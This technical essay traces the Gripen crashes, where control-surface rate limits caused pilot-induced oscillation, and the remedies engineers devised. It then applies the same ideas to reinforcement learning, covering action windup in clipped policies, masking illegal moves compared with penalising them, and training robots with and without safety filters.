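The first prototype of Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen crashed in February 1989 as it came in to land. Four years later, the same test pilot was flying another Gripen when it crashed in Stockholm. In *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), Sweden's accident investigation board, Statens haverikommission, blamed flaws in the control system for both crashes. People inside the project knew about the control problems before 1989. According to the air force magazine FV-nytt (1994), a parliamentary commission later found that the government should have described them more clearly to parliament.

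The Stockholm crash happened on 8 August 1993, during a display over a water festival. As the pilot came out of a slow left turn, he moved the stick right and slightly forward to roll level. The movement was about as large as in rehearsal, but this time the wing met the air at nearly 22 degrees. The display limit was 20 degrees, and above that angle the computer switches off an automatic roll correction. The pilot was therefore already holding the stick 2 degrees to the right, and the usual movement took it to its stop.

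The Gripen rolled about 20 degrees past level. The pilot moved the stick left and forward to correct this, and the control surfaces reached their top speed. The delay between moving the stick and the nose responding grew from under 100 milliseconds to around 800, according to an analysis quoted by the National Research Council. The aircraft swung back past level and dropped its nose, and the pilot pulled the stick back hard. The Gripen is unstable and its computer uses the same surfaces to keep it steady, so the computer was also raising the nose at that moment. The nose shot up, the surfaces could not move fast enough to stop it, and the aircraft stalled about 2.5 seconds after the end of the turn. The pilot ejected unhurt.

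The pilot told investigators that it felt like sitting on top of a ball. The stick had a simple spring and gave no feedback about the control surfaces. A warning light covered this limit, but engineers had delayed every warning by about one second to reduce false alarms, without analysing how the delay would affect each one. When the light came on, the pilot was already pushing the stick fully forward and had no control left. A few months earlier, official test pilots had found the light a nuisance in hard manoeuvres, including rolls at low speed, and recommended lowering the warning level or removing it.

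Statens haverikommission concluded that the control system let the pilot request movements that the control surfaces could not make in time. Saab, the manufacturer, had evidence of this because a test engineer had made the simulated aircraft stall with a few full stick movements, and a test pilot had repeated it with more difficulty. The reviewers judged the margin sufficient because pilots do not normally fly like that, ticked "No action", and left the problem out of the pilots' manual. The aircraft's delayed response then led the pilot to fly differently from how the reviewers had assumed.

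### Why experience did not help

The Stockholm pilot had 4,364 hours of military flying, 115 of them in the Gripen. Skill may have made matters worse, because the pilot reacted quickly and firmly, which normally worked well in that aircraft. A sensible response can still be wrong when the feedback is misleading, as in a much later case where an F/A-22 flew through another aircraft's wake and began to oscillate with its tail moving at maximum speed. FlightGlobal's *Wake turbulence led to overstressing and $3.6 million-worth of damage to airframe* describes that pilot's inputs as "appropriate for the sensed motion".

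These accidents showed several of the measurable signs of pressure, including large requests, a request gap and oscillation. But the pilots wanted level flight or a gentle climb. They did not want to defeat the limit or know that they had reached it. The request gap accumulated, but their behaviour doesn't require a build-up inside the pilot. The National Research Council cites a study that modelled the pilot as a purely proportional controller, which responds only to the current error, and found the same sudden onset.

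The pilots also had only seconds to adapt, while a program in training may meet the same limit millions of times. Practice cures some oscillations. Tests of Saab's J-35 fighter in 1960 produced 15 incidents, and in 7 of them the pilot was flying the aircraft for the first time. The council considers such episodes part of learning an aircraft, but says that familiarity does not remove oscillations caused by excessive delay. The accidents are therefore good evidence that a capable adapter can worsen the effects of a hidden limit in the moment, but weak evidence about what it would do after long training against that limit.

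### Repairing the timing

Lars Rundqwist, who had co-written the 1989 review of windup remedies, worked at Saab on a fix that requires no action from the pilot. *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) describes software limiters that restrict how fast the commands can change before they reach the hydraulics. An ordinary software limiter would bring back the delay, so these use phase compensation to counteract it.

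A patent, *Method and apparatus for phase compensation in a vehicle control system*, describes the circuit, which filters the difference between the limiter's input and output and subtracts the result from the pilot's request. This is close to back-calculation. The signal inside the limiter can no longer run far ahead of the surface, so when the pilot reverses the stick, the surface reverses soon afterwards. At best, the ±45° request in the table would still produce a swing of 22.5 degrees, but without the quarter-second delay.

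The drawback is that the surface can briefly sit in a different position from the one the pilot commands. *Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for Alleviation of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (2005) reports that such limiters recover much of the lost timing while keeping this error small. The pilot knows no more about the limit than before, but the aircraft again responds when the pilot expects it to.

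French engineers went further with the Rafale fighter. They recorded pilots' stick movements in a simulator, replayed them automatically across the whole range of flight conditions, and looked for every case that came near a physical limit. Then they changed the software so that no stick movement could reach such a limit. This reduces performance somewhat, and the computer sometimes ignores the pilot's input. The French procurement agency told Statens haverikommission, the Swedish accident investigators, that the Rafale had no oscillation problem after about 1,300 flight hours. The investigators worried that pilots protected in this way might pay less attention to how the aircraft is flying.

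In *Anti-Windup Flight Control Design for Agile Aerospace Vehicles*, Pszczolkowski, Wallner and colleagues (2026) simulated an automatically controlled vehicle whose steering fins had limits on position, speed and acceleration. They compared a classical single-gain correction, a direct linear design and a model recovery design. All three lowered the bound on how strongly disturbances could affect the vehicle and clearly improved its recovery from them. The designers assumed that the controller could not observe everything inside the actuator, so they gave it a model of the speed limit. The simulation did not include a pilot, so it does not show how a person would adapt to the corrected vehicle.

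### Letting the pilot feel the limit

The Swedish investigators compared the pilot's situation to approaching a fire without being able to feel the heat. Heat rises gradually and gives a person time to stop, whereas a warning light is only on or off. A joint review group from Saab and the defence procurement agency wanted a similarly gradual signal that would naturally make a pilot ease off as the system neared overload. But the group decided against providing it through the stick, because the added complexity seemed to outweigh the benefit. The immediate changes included gentler control laws and a warning light without the one-second delay.

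*Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting* (Klyde, 2022) describes the "Smart-Cue", which makes the stick push back with a force based on the gap between where the control surface is and where it would be without the speed limit. The "Smart-Gain" instead reduces the effect of the pilot's stick movements. Klyde evaluated both in a Learjet that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, with pilots making precision landings from an approach that started to one side of the runway. A later design, the SAFE-Cue, combines a force with a gain reduction, and Klyde argues that both are needed.

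However, a force on the stick both signals the gap to the pilot and makes large requests physically harder, as the stiffening stick did in older aircraft. If oscillations then become rarer, either effect could be responsible. To separate them, researchers would need to compare the resisting stick with a signal that gives the same information without resistance, such as a tone that rises with the gap.

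## A policy whose actions are silently clipped or blocked

A program in training gets the long practice that the pilots lacked. But practice only helps if different requests lead to different outcomes, and all requests past the clipping limit lead to the same one.

### How the mean of a clipped policy winds up

In many programs that control motors, a neural network takes the current state and outputs the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. The program draws its requested action $a$ at random from this distribution. Training moves the mean towards the requests that received more reward.

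Suppose something outside the program clips every request at 1, so the executed action is $\min(a, 1)$. Let $Q$ be the return that follows an executed action and $p(a)$ the probability density of the request. The policy gradient, which is the slope of the expected return $J$ as the mean changes, is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\mu} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(\min(a,1))\;\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}\right]$$

Every request above 1 earns the same return, $Q(1)$. We can subtract that constant from all the returns without changing the result, because $a - \mu$ averages zero. The requests above 1 then drop out, and integration by parts gives

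$$\frac{dJ}{d\mu} = \int_{-\infty}^{1} \left[Q(a) - Q(1)\right]\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,p(a)\,da = \int_{-\infty}^{1} Q'(a)\,p(a)\,da$$

The gradient is the average slope of the return among requests inside the bound, times the share of requests that land there. With a mean of 3 and a spread of 0.5, the bound is four spreads below the mean, so only about 3 requests in 100,000 fall inside it.

Now suppose the task changes so that the best action is 0 and each unit above it lowers the return by one point. The table shows how long the mean takes to get back to 1 with a spread of 0.5, a step size of 0.01 and an exact gradient.

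| Mean | Requests inside the bound, per 100,000 | Updates to return to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15,900 | 180 |
| 2 | 2,300 | 1,100 |
| 2.5 | 135 | 13,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 400,000 |

Without the clip, moving the mean from 3 back to 1 would take 200 updates. Real programs also have to estimate the gradient from samples. At a mean of 3, about 97% of batches of 1,000 requests contain no requests inside the bound. All the returns in such a batch are the same, so it provides no information about which way to move the mean.

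The mean can get that far out because the same formula also applies to outward movement. While a higher executed action still earns more, the few requests that fall inside the bound earn less than the rest, so the gradient moves the mean outward. This drift slows as the mean gets farther from the bound. If the spread never changed, moving out would take as long as moving back. But programs often start with a wide spread and narrow it as they learn, and in this example the gradient itself tends to narrow it. With a spread of 1, the mean drifts from 1 to 3 in about 2,200 updates. If the spread then falls to 0.5, the return takes 400,000 updates.

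This is windup in the strict sense, with the policy's mean in place of the PI controller's integral. The main difference is that the integral grows for as long as the error lasts, while the policy's drift fades. The drift is also hard to detect from outside, because means of 2 and 3 both produce an executed action of 1 almost every time.

### Restoring the missing signal

*Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* calls this fault "action windup" and reports it in a simulated space shuttle gliding back to Earth. The program chose the shape and duration of each stretch of the flight. It received more reward for covering more latitude and for finishing at the right height, speed and angle. With ordinary training, the mean action drifted past its limit in several parts of the flight and stayed there.

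The remedy is an extra loss term, a quantity that training tries to keep small. For actions scaled to lie between −1 and 1, it is roughly

$$c \sum_j \max\left(|\mu_j| - 0.9,\; 0\right)^2$$

where $j$ runs over the components of the action. The weight $c$ doubles when the average excess is well above a target and halves when it is well below. Like back-calculation, this pulls the stored number back in proportion to its excess. At a mean of 3, the slope of the term is $4.2c$ even if no request ever falls inside the bound, whereas the reward in the example above provides a slope of 0.00003.

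Across 1,000 randomized starts, the program trained with this term had an average return of 34.67 and always met the final conditions. Without the term, the average return was 28.65 and the shuttle missed the final conditions seven times. The size of the gain is uncertain because the comparison doesn't include the variation between repeated training runs. Engineers also have to know the limit to write the term, although the policy never receives it as an input.

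A different approach keeps the expected gradient and removes noise from the estimate. When a request lands beyond the bound, the standard method multiplies its return by $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$, which in the example is a random number with a typical size of 2. This variation is meaningless because all those requests had the same effect. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, give them all the same weight instead, which they derive from the total probability of landing beyond the bound:

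$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mu} \log P(a \ge 1) = \frac{p(1)}{P(a \ge 1)} \approx 0.0003 \quad \text{for } \mu = 3,\ \sigma = 0.5$$

They proved that this estimate has the same average as the standard one and never has a higher variance. They then tested it on ten simulated control tasks, with 50 training runs per setting. The new estimate significantly improved the average return over the whole of training on seven tasks with PPO and on four with TRPO, a related algorithm. In longer training on a simulated humanoid, it raised the average return from 3,107 to 3,650 with PPO and from 2,744 to 3,353 with TRPO. In simple one-step problems, the advantage almost disappeared when each update used 100 samples instead of 5, as expected of a method that only reduces noise. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) extends the idea to a wider class of policies and proves a stronger reduction in variance.

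This method stops noise from moving the mean at random, but it cannot bring back a mean that has already drifted far past the bound. Its expected gradient is the same as before, so at a mean of 3 the gradient towards the bound is still only 0.00003.

A third remedy is to use a distribution that cannot produce a request beyond the limit. The Beta distribution covers only the range from 0 to 1, and a designer can rescale it to the permitted range, so that every request takes effect as drawn. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), which trains a legged robot to skateboard, gives the proof that the resulting gradient is unbiased. *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2021) compared Beta and Gaussian policies on two control tasks. The Beta policy did better on both, and its success rate in a car-racing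 game was 63% higher.

These gains do not all come from removing the clip. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that a Beta policy doubled PPO's return on a humanoid task, but it also gives an example in which a Beta policy spreads the gradient more evenly across samples, a benefit unrelated to the boundary.

Designers still choose Beta policies because of problems at the action limits. *SOMA* (2026), about a four-legged robot that moves stacks of objects, uses one on the grounds that clipping concentrates probability at the limits, weakens the gradients there and stalls training. Krasowski and colleagues describe the same effect with projection, which leads a learner to try actions on the edge of the safe set disproportionately often.

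Fujita and Maeda point out that if the limit itself is the best action, a Beta policy has to become almost deterministic to choose it reliably, while a clipped Gaussian only has to move its mean outward. A clipped policy therefore learns to hold an action at its limit through the same drift that causes windup.

### When a value estimate pushes requests outward

Actor-critic methods can produce a strong signal in the wrong direction, which is worse than the lack of signal described so far. These methods train two networks, an actor (the policy) and a critic that estimates the value of each action. In one common version, training shifts the action the actor requests in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

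Suppose the return equals the executed action and the limit is again 1. The critic has fitted a straight line to data that only includes actions up to 1. If the actor requests 3, the line predicts a value of 3 with a slope of 1, but the true value is 1 and the true slope is 0. The actor therefore gets the same gradient toward larger actions however far past the limit it has gone. At a mean of 3, this gradient is about 30,000 times as large as in the clipped Gaussian example.

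Storing the executed action in the training record instead of the requested one does not fix this, because the record then contains no actions beyond 1 and so nothing that contradicts the straight line. Markgraf and colleagues note that a critic trained only on permitted actions learns nothing meaningful outside the permitted set.

The designer can also clip the request before passing it to the critic. This removes the false gradient, but beyond the limit the executed action no longer changes with the request, so the gradient is exactly zero. Storing requests with their true outcomes also produces a flat value estimate there, because of action aliasing. Both fixes can therefore leave the actor with no gradient instead of a wrong one, and it still needs something else, such as a penalty on the request gap, to bring its requests back within the limit.

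Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space*, observed the outward push while training simulated soccer players. A player could dash, turn, tackle or kick, and chose settings such as dash power, from 0 to 100. After a few hundred updates, the requested settings routinely exceeded their limits, and with further training they grew toward "astronomically large values". The critic's slope continued to push settings upward after they had passed their limits. The critic was trained on the actor's raw outputs, so storing the requested settings had not prevented the problem either.

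Hausknecht and Stone compared three fixes, training two players with each for 3 million updates. The first fix set the slope to zero whenever it would push a setting further past its limit. The players still requested dashes with a power of 120. Hausknecht and Stone suspect that updates to other settings caused this, because all the settings share one network. The second fix squeezed each setting into its range with an S-shaped function. The settings stayed legal but stuck at their extremes, and the players repeated the same action at every step. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* criticizes such functions on related grounds, because their input can keep growing with no further effect on the output, which just moves the windup to the input.

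The third fix, inverting gradients, multiplies the critic's slope for a setting $p$ by

$$\begin{cases} \dfrac{p_{\max} - p}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}} & \text{if the slope favours a higher } p \\[8pt] \dfrac{p - p_{\min}}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}} & \text{if it favours a lower } p \end{cases}$$

If the dash power is 90 and the critic's gradient would raise it, the gradient is multiplied by 0.1. At 120 the factor is −0.2, so the same gradient lowers the power. If the gradient would instead lower the power at 120, the factor is 1.2 and the power falls quickly.

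Both players trained with inverted gradients learned to score, and their dash power reached 98.8. Neither the zeroing nor the squashing players could even approach the ball reliably. Two players per method is a small sample, but Hausknecht and Stone trained five more with inverted gradients, and all five learned to score. Three of the seven scored more reliably than the program that had won the 2012 RoboCup simulation league.

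When the requested action exceeds the limit, the inverted gradient resembles back-calculation because the correction grows with the gap between the request and the limit. The correction also scales with the critic's slope, so it is zero where the critic is flat. Inverted gradients therefore help when a false slope pushes requests further past the limit, but not when the critic gives no signal. The anti-windup loss acts in both cases because its pull does not depend on the critic, though it must be strong enough to outweigh a false slope. An engineer can tell which problem a learner has by checking the critic's slope at the requested action.

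Other methods adjust the update only when an action is at or past its limit. *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL* (2016) uses a variant of inverted gradients that changes the gradient only when an action violates the bounds. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* trains a PI controller as the actor. Steps at which the controller's output is saturated don't contribute to the actor's update, but the method still stores them for later training. The controller also learns the strength of its back-calculation, which affects how it recovers from saturation, and it can learn this only if it sometimes hits its limit.

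### Masking illegal moves or penalizing them

Discrete actions, such as moves in a game, can't overshoot a bound, and a policy that chooses among them has no mean action that could drift past one. A designer can penalize illegal moves or mask them.

In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) compared masking illegal actions with penalizing them in a small real-time strategy game. The program controlled a base and a worker and earned points for gathering resources, up to about 40 per game. At each step it had to pick a square containing one of its own units, so larger maps had more illegal choices. Some programs received a mask that excluded illegal squares, while others received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each illegal move. Each set-up had four training runs of 500,000 steps.

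| Map | Chance that a random square holds a usable unit | Best return with any penalty | Return with the mask | Return after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 0.5 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 1 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.35% | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 |

The masked programs found their first reward within the first 0.1% of training on every map. On the 10 × 10 map, the penalized programs took between 1.6% and 3.4% of training to find theirs, and they never learned the task.

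The size of the penalty was also hard to get right. With a penalty of 1, programs on the smallest map stopped making illegal moves but gathered nothing. With no penalty, programs on the largest map picked an empty square about 198 times in a 200-step game.

*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) argues that penalties teach legality poorly because they mix a fixed fact, whether the move is legal, with a noisy reward. It proposes learning the mask instead.

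Masking can also cause problems if the training update ignores it. Huang and Ontañón tested a version in which the program chose actions from the masked probabilities but computed its updates from the unmasked ones. The updates therefore misrepresented how the actions were chosen, as they do when an executed action is treated as the learner's own choice. This version still did well, with returns of at least 38.5 on every map, but its policy changed much more sharply between updates. On the largest map, it needed 49% of training to master the task, compared with 18% for correct masking.

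### How refusals in one place suppress legal moves elsewhere

In many games, a move is illegal almost everywhere but essential in a few places. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) studies such moves in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. One of them, descending, works only on a staircase. Without a mask to rule out illegal moves, a program tries descending in corridors, where it has no effect, so training makes the action less likely there. Because one network handles every state, the action also becomes less likely on staircases the program has not yet reached.

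For a simplified policy with $n$ actions, they proved that the probability of the move at its first legal opportunity is at most

$$\frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

where $K$ adds up the effect of all the earlier updates. The proof assumes that the illegal move is always worse than some legal one, and that the network represents the new state similarly to those it has visited. A bonus for random behaviour puts a floor under the probability, but it also slows learning.

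The measurements fit this account. In Craftax, the probability of descending when standing on a staircase fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and it stayed under 1% for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, the probability stayed between about 50% and 100%.

The final scores, however, were much closer. With the largest network, the unmasked programs eventually reached a return of 43.9, against 45.6 for the masked ones, and in a simpler version of the game they scored slightly higher, 19.2 against 18.9. Leaving the moves unmasked therefore mainly slowed learning here, whereas in Huang and Ontañón's much shorter training the penalized programs never recovered on the larger maps.

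Suppression has the opposite effect to windup, because the learner stops doing something it is allowed to do. The signal is also correct in the states where the learner received it. The error arises because a shared network generalizes from those states to others where the rule does not apply.

### What happens when the mask comes off

Huang and Ontañón also removed the mask after training. The programs kept 84% of their return on the smallest map and 43% on the largest, where they picked an empty square about 150 times per game. They still did far better on the larger maps than programs trained with penalties.

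In experiments by Zabounidis and colleagues, removing the mask cut returns in Craftax from as high as 45.6 to −0.9. In a simple corridor task, programs that had scored 0.9 to 1.0 with the mask scored 0.1 to 0.3 without it. The results in the strategy game were probably different because its gathering task needed the same two units again and again, so a program could do fairly well by repeating the same choices. In Craftax, the legal moves depend on where the player stands and what it carries.

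Masking leaves this gap because it sets the gradient for an illegal move to zero. The program never learns that the move is bad, and nothing trains its network to distinguish states where the move is legal from states where it is not. Zabounidis and colleagues found that, in masked programs, the network's internal activity in the two kinds of state had a correlation of 0.8 or more.

Zabounidis and colleagues keep the mask during training but also have the network predict which moves are legal, and they correct its mistakes. This lowered the correlation to about 0.4. When they replaced the true mask with the network's own predictions, the largest network scored 43.2 in Craftax, compared with −0.9 for a program trained with the mask alone. With the true mask still in place, learning the rule raised the largest network's return from 45.6 to 48.8 but did not help two smaller ones. The method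 needs correct labels for legal and illegal moves throughout training, and the researchers expect label errors to worsen the predictions.

*VAM* (2026), which trains a language model to play chess, includes the mask of allowed moves in the state the model sees. A move outside the mask incurs a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. The model can then read which moves are allowed instead of inferring them from refusals, but someone still has to supply the list.

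## Robots trained with and without their safety filters

A drone that sets four rotor thrusts fifty times a second has no list of legal moves for a mask to use, so engineers let its policy output any command and put a safety filter between the policy and the motors. They can turn the filter on only after training, run it during training without signaling its overrides to the learner, or run it during training and signal each override. Studies whose results seem to conflict on whether filters harm learners have often used different options.

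### How a filter decides

A request can be harmless now and still make a crash unavoidable. A drone flying fast towards a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but it may already be too close to stop. The filter therefore has to check whether the robot could still stay safe after carrying out the request.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used a model predictive safety filter on a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0. At each step, the filter uses a model of the drone to plan the next 0.4 seconds. The plan must keep the drone within its limits on position, speed and tilt, with a margin for errors in the model. It must also end in a region where a simple backup controller can keep the drone safe indefinitely. Among all such plans, the filter looks for the one whose first action is closest to the request:

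$$\min_{u_0, u_1, \dots}\ \lVert u_0 - a^{\text{req}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{over all plans } u_0, u_1, \dots \text{ that stay safe and end in the backup region}$$

The filter executes $u_0$, discards the rest of the plan and plans again at the next step. If a safe plan can begin with the request, $u_0$ equals the request.

This is a form of projection, which Krasowski and colleagues found awkward in practice. Small numerical errors can leave the planner without a solution, so it needs a fallback. Projection also puts the executed action on the edge of the safe set, so a few unsafe requests in a row can quickly leave the learner with very few safe actions.

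### Why a policy can chatter against a filter

Suppose a drone can accelerate at 4 metres per second squared in either direction and acts ten times a second. Its target is behind a wall. Its policy, trained without a filter, always requests full thrust towards the target. A simple filter allows a request only if the drone could still stop before the wall afterwards, and otherwise applies full reverse thrust. Starting at rest 6 centimetres from the wall, the drone does this:

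| Time (s) | Distance to wall (cm) | Speed towards wall (m/s) | Requested thrust | Executed thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | +4 | −4 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | +4 | −4 |
| 0.3 | 4 | −0.4 | +4 | +4 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0 | +4 | +4 |

After 0.4 seconds the drone is back where it started, and the cycle repeats forever. The filter blocks half of the requests, and the motors keep switching between full forward and full reverse. A policy that hovered 4 centimetres from the wall would be just as close on average, and the filter would block none of its requests.

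This is chattering. The policy in the example has no memory and its request never changes, so chattering doesn't require windup.

Engineers can reduce chattering by changing the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had their filter also predict the policy's next command and keep the corrections small over two steps instead of one. This made flight smoother for every policy they tested and took little extra computation. They also tried changing how the policy was trained.

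### The drone in simulation

The simulated drone had to fly a three-dimensional figure of eight in five seconds. It earned up to 1 point per step for staying close to the path, so a perfect flight would score 250. But the position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so a drone that stayed within them had to cut the ends of the figure short.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained all their policies with PPO, five times per set-up, and tested them from 100 starting states. The standard policies trained without a filter, and some lost a fixed number of points whenever they broke a limit. For the "safe" policies, the filter ran throughout training, each override incurred a penalty of $\alpha$ times the squared request gap, and every episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan.

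| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Roughness of inputs with filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 83% |
| Standard, penalty 0.01 | 208 | 229 | 10.0 | 78% |
| Standard, penalty 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 4.7 | 67% |
| Standard, penalty 1 | 199 | 207 | 3.2 | 75% |
| Safe, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 213 | 11 | 9.4 | 0.2% |
| Safe, $\alpha = 1$ | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.2% |
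| Safe, $\alpha = 10$ | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.2% |
| Safe, $\alpha = 100$ | 202 | 202 | 3.0 | 0.2% |

Without a penalty, the standard policies fell from 222 points to 200 when the filter was turned on. Being unprepared for the filter explains only part of that loss, because the standard policies had earned some of the 222 by flying outside the limits, which no filtered policy can do. The best safe policies reached 214, so at least 14 of the 22 lost points were avoidable. They also flew with less than half the roughness, a measure of how much the rotor commands changed from step to step.

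The returns within each group varied by about 14 to 17 points, so these differences are modest. The gain in learning speed was larger. Policies trained with the filter and safe starts reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than standard policies, and needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200. However, each step took about five times as long to compute. This matters less on a real robot, where steps are slow and crashes are expensive.

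Penalties alone recovered about 10 of the 14 points. A standard policy that lost 0.1 points for each violation reached 210 with the filter on, although it had trained without it. The policy had learned roughly where the limits were, so the filter seldom needed to correct it. However, it broke a limit in two thirds of its training steps, which would be unacceptable on a physical drone.

### The real drone

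In the physical tests, the drone flew a flat figure of eight twice in 15 seconds, and the maximum score was 375. The policies had been trained in simulation, and each set-up was tested in five flights with the filter on.

On the real drone, the standard policy without a penalty averaged 264 and the safe policy with $\alpha = 1$ averaged 316, a much clearer difference than in simulation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the model fitted the real drone less well, which made the filter more cautious and the conditions less like those in which the standard policy had trained.

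A penalty for violations again closed most of the gap. A standard policy that lost 1 point per violation scored 312, and its inputs were smoother than those of the 316-point policy (144 against 200). The real flights therefore show that a policy benefits from training that reflects its limits, but they are weaker evidence that the filter has to be present during that training.

### Dependence on the filter

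The policy that scored 214 in simulation scored 31 when the researchers removed its filter. During training, the filter had corrected almost every request that would have taken the drone out of bounds. The policy had therefore never learned what happens when such a request takes effect, and it had come to rely on the corrections.

The penalty was meant to discourage this. In theory even a tiny penalty should be enough, because a refused request gains nothing over requesting the executed action directly, and it lowers the reward. In practice a weak penalty is easy for the learner to miss. With $\alpha = 1$, a request gap of 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.01, when the maximum per step is 1. With $\alpha = 10$ the reduction is 0.1, and the policies trained that way had an average return of 211 with or without the filter. Raising $\alpha$ to 100 lowered the return to 202, so the weight has a useful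 middle range, much like the tracking time in back-calculation.

Even at $\alpha = 10$, the return without the filter varied by 50 points, so some flights still went badly. Every group of policies also broke limits once the filter was gone. A good average return without the filter therefore doesn't justify removing it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend keeping the filter on, in which case a policy's dependence on it does no harm.

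The safe policies differed from the standard ones in three ways, so the table cannot show the filter's effect without the penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tested every combination of the three changes. Penalizing corrections raised the return and smoothed the inputs, and combining all three gave the best return. A learner might still do well with the filter alone, given enough training.

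### A proof that the filter alone can be enough

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about a learner that trains inside a safety filter, receives no information about it and later runs with the same filter. Under certain assumptions, this learner can get as close as we like to the return of the best policy that never breaks the safety rule.

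The proof starts with the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A safe action is one that is certain to keep the robot in this set. A perfect filter, written $\phi(s, a)$ for the action it executes when the learner requests $a$ in state $s$, has two properties:

1. Whatever the learner requests, the executed action is safe.
2. If the request is safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

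The first property means that no unsafe action gets through. The second means that the learner can get any safe action by requesting it. So as the learner tries every possible request, the executed actions cover all the safe actions and nothing else. Choosing the best request is then equivalent to choosing the best safe action:

$$\max_{\text{all } a} \left\{ r(s, \phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\right] \right\} = \max_{\text{safe } a} \left\{ r(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s, a\right] \right\}$$

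Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. The left side defines the best value a learner can reach inside the filter, and the right side defines the best value under a hard safety rule. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, an equation of this kind has only one solution, so the two best values are equal.

If a learner's policy comes within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best value achievable with the filter on, the actions the filter executes for it also come within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's value. Ordinary learning methods can find such a policy. A fixed filter only changes how the world responds to some actions, so any algorithm guaranteed to converge in a world with fixed rules will also converge with the filter on.

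Oh and colleagues tested this with a simulated car in two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. One filter simulated each action the learner requested, followed by a backup manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop safely. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task. The filtered learners matched or beat two unfiltered methods, one that limited average violations and one that ended the episode at each crash. In the circling task, learners with the simulating filter also learned faster and earned the highest return. No learner received a signal when a filter overrode its request, so the experiment shows that learning can work without that signal, but not whether the signal would have helped.

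### Indifference between an allowed request and a refused one

The theorem's guarantee covers the actions a robot executes but not the actions it requests. Suppose the robot can request three speeds. Requesting slow earns a reward of 1, and requesting medium earns 2. Fast is unsafe, so the filter replaces it with medium, and requesting fast earns the same reward as requesting medium.

The learner therefore earns 2 whether it requests medium every time, fast every time or any mixture of the two. All of these policies are optimal, although their intervention rates range from zero to 100%.

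Training does not necessarily settle whether the learner requests medium or fast. If a policy stores a score for each speed, turns the scores into probabilities, and is updated with the exact policy gradient, then medium and fast stay equally likely when they start that way. But if fast starts out slightly more likely, its lead grows while the probability of slow falls, because the gradient raises the score of the more likely of two equally good actions by more. The learner ends up requesting the refused speed more often than before, even though it gets no extra reward for doing so.

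A filter that replaces fast with a random safe speed avoids this tie, because fast then earns 1.5 on average and the learner has a reason to prefer medium. This may partly explain why, in Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor task, learners whose filter substituted random safe actions relied on it much less, and earned more on average, than learners whose filter projected to the nearest safe action.

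### What happens when the assumptions fail

The indifference becomes important when one of the theorem's assumptions fails. Compare a learner that always requests medium with one that requests medium and fast equally often:

| Situation | Always medium | Half medium, half fast |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 2 | 2 |
| The filter is too strict and executes slow for both requests | 1 | 1 |
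| The filter changes and now replaces fast with slow | 2 | 1.5 |
| The filter changes and now allows fast, which earns 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| The filter is gone, and fast causes a crash that costs 10 | 2 | −4 |

The perfect filter has to be the least restrictive one possible. If it also blocks safe actions, the learner can still find the best policy the filter allows, but that policy may be worse than the best safe one. Real filters usually do block some safe actions. The drone's filter, for instance, kept a margin for model errors. Oh and colleagues say that calculating the safe set exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, and their car tasks had 40 and 72 observed quantities.

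They therefore also tested a filter that used a neural network to estimate how safe each state was. It let some violations through, though fewer than either unfiltered method. Returns still matched or exceeded the unfiltered ones, so the result can hold with a moderately inaccurate filter, at least in these two tasks. The filter's quality still affected the outcome, since the learner earned significantly less in the circling task than it did with the simulating filter.

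The filter also has to stay the same. Oh and colleagues built their neural filter before training the policies, so their experiments do not test what happens if it changes later. In the three-speed example, the indifferent learner loses return if the filter starts replacing fast with something worse, but it discovers immediately when fast becomes legal. A learner that has stopped requesting fast may take a long time to notice. Signalling overrides to the learner can therefore slow its recovery after a limit is lifted, unless it is also notified of the change.

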